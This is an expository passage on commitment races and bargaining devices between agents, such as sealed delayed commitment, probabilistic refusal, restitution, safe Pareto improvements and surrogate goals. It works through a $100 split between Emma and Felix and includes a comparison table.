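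Suppose the period is one minute. Emma registers a demand for $60 one second after the start, and Felix registers his a second later, before he has seen hers. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep the demand or withdraw it. Only the person with the later deadline may make this decision depend on the other's. Felix's deadline is later, so he can write "withdraw if Emma keeps hers", while Emma has to choose unconditionally. If she keeps her demand, his lapses, and they divide the money 60–40.

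Without seals, Emma would announce at once that she was keeping her demand, and the announcement would bind her before the minute was over. The protocol lets anyone who learns her decision early cancel her commitment, so she has a reason to keep the decision secret.

The delay leaves a race to register first. Being first is worth $20 here, so each agent might spend up to $20 on a faster connection. A second race could follow, because an agent that seals its decision immediately has probably decided not to withdraw, and the other may give way after seeing this. A compulsory wait before sealing would prevent this second race. An agent could also announce its decision and pay an intermediary to seal it, which would make the announcement believable without giving anyone the proof needed to cancel it.

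Felix can still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for never coming second, and then they get nothing. The protocol also works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. Nobody has explained how to persuade powerful agents to give up that option, and those who are good at committing first have the least reason to agree.

### Agents that have already bound themselves

These devices act at different points in a quarrel, and most of them work best before anyone has made a commitment.

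| Device | First punishment | Clash of commitments | Cycle of revenge | Open to an agent already bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic refusal | Makes it rarer, by removing the gain from overreaching | Avoids almost two in three here | Prevents it if both accept refusals as part of the rule | Not if bound to refuse every unfair offer |
| Restitution | Replaces it with repayment | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it only if both agree on the debt | Yes, if bound to impose a loss but not a particular harm |
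| Safe Pareto improvement | Can replace it with something cheaper | Leaves the demands incompatible but reduces the damage | Prevents it if both honour the result | Only if the commitment leaves room for it |
| Surrogate goal | Redirects it | Makes it harmless to the target | Doesn't prevent it by itself | Probably not |
| Delayed commitment | Prevents it only where a clash would have caused it | Prevents it if the second side withdraws | Doesn't stop one that has begun | No |

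A surrogate goal probably has to be in place before the demand is set, so that the agent who holds the goal also sets the demand. If Emma's agent already cares about money being burned when it decides how much to ask for, it has something to lose and will be careful. If Emma sets the demand herself, knowing that any threat will soon target something she doesn't care about, she can be greedy at less risk to herself, and Felix has less reason to accept the arrangement.

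Probabilistic refusal still helps when only one side is bound. If Emma can't lower her demand, Felix gets nearly $27 on average by following the rule and nothing by always refusing. He could get $40 by always accepting, but that would reward people for binding themselves as Emma did. *Ultimatum game* recommends the same caution towards a robot whose code rejects anything below $9 out of $10, giving it $9 at most 55% of the time unless it is simply part of nature, like the boulder in the road.

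If Emma and Felix are both bound, the outcome depends on how their commitments are worded. A commitment to demand $60 may not cover what happens after the demand fails, so they could still agree to toss a coin for the money. A commitment never to accept a deal worth less than $60 rules out the coin toss, since it is worth only $50 to each of them.
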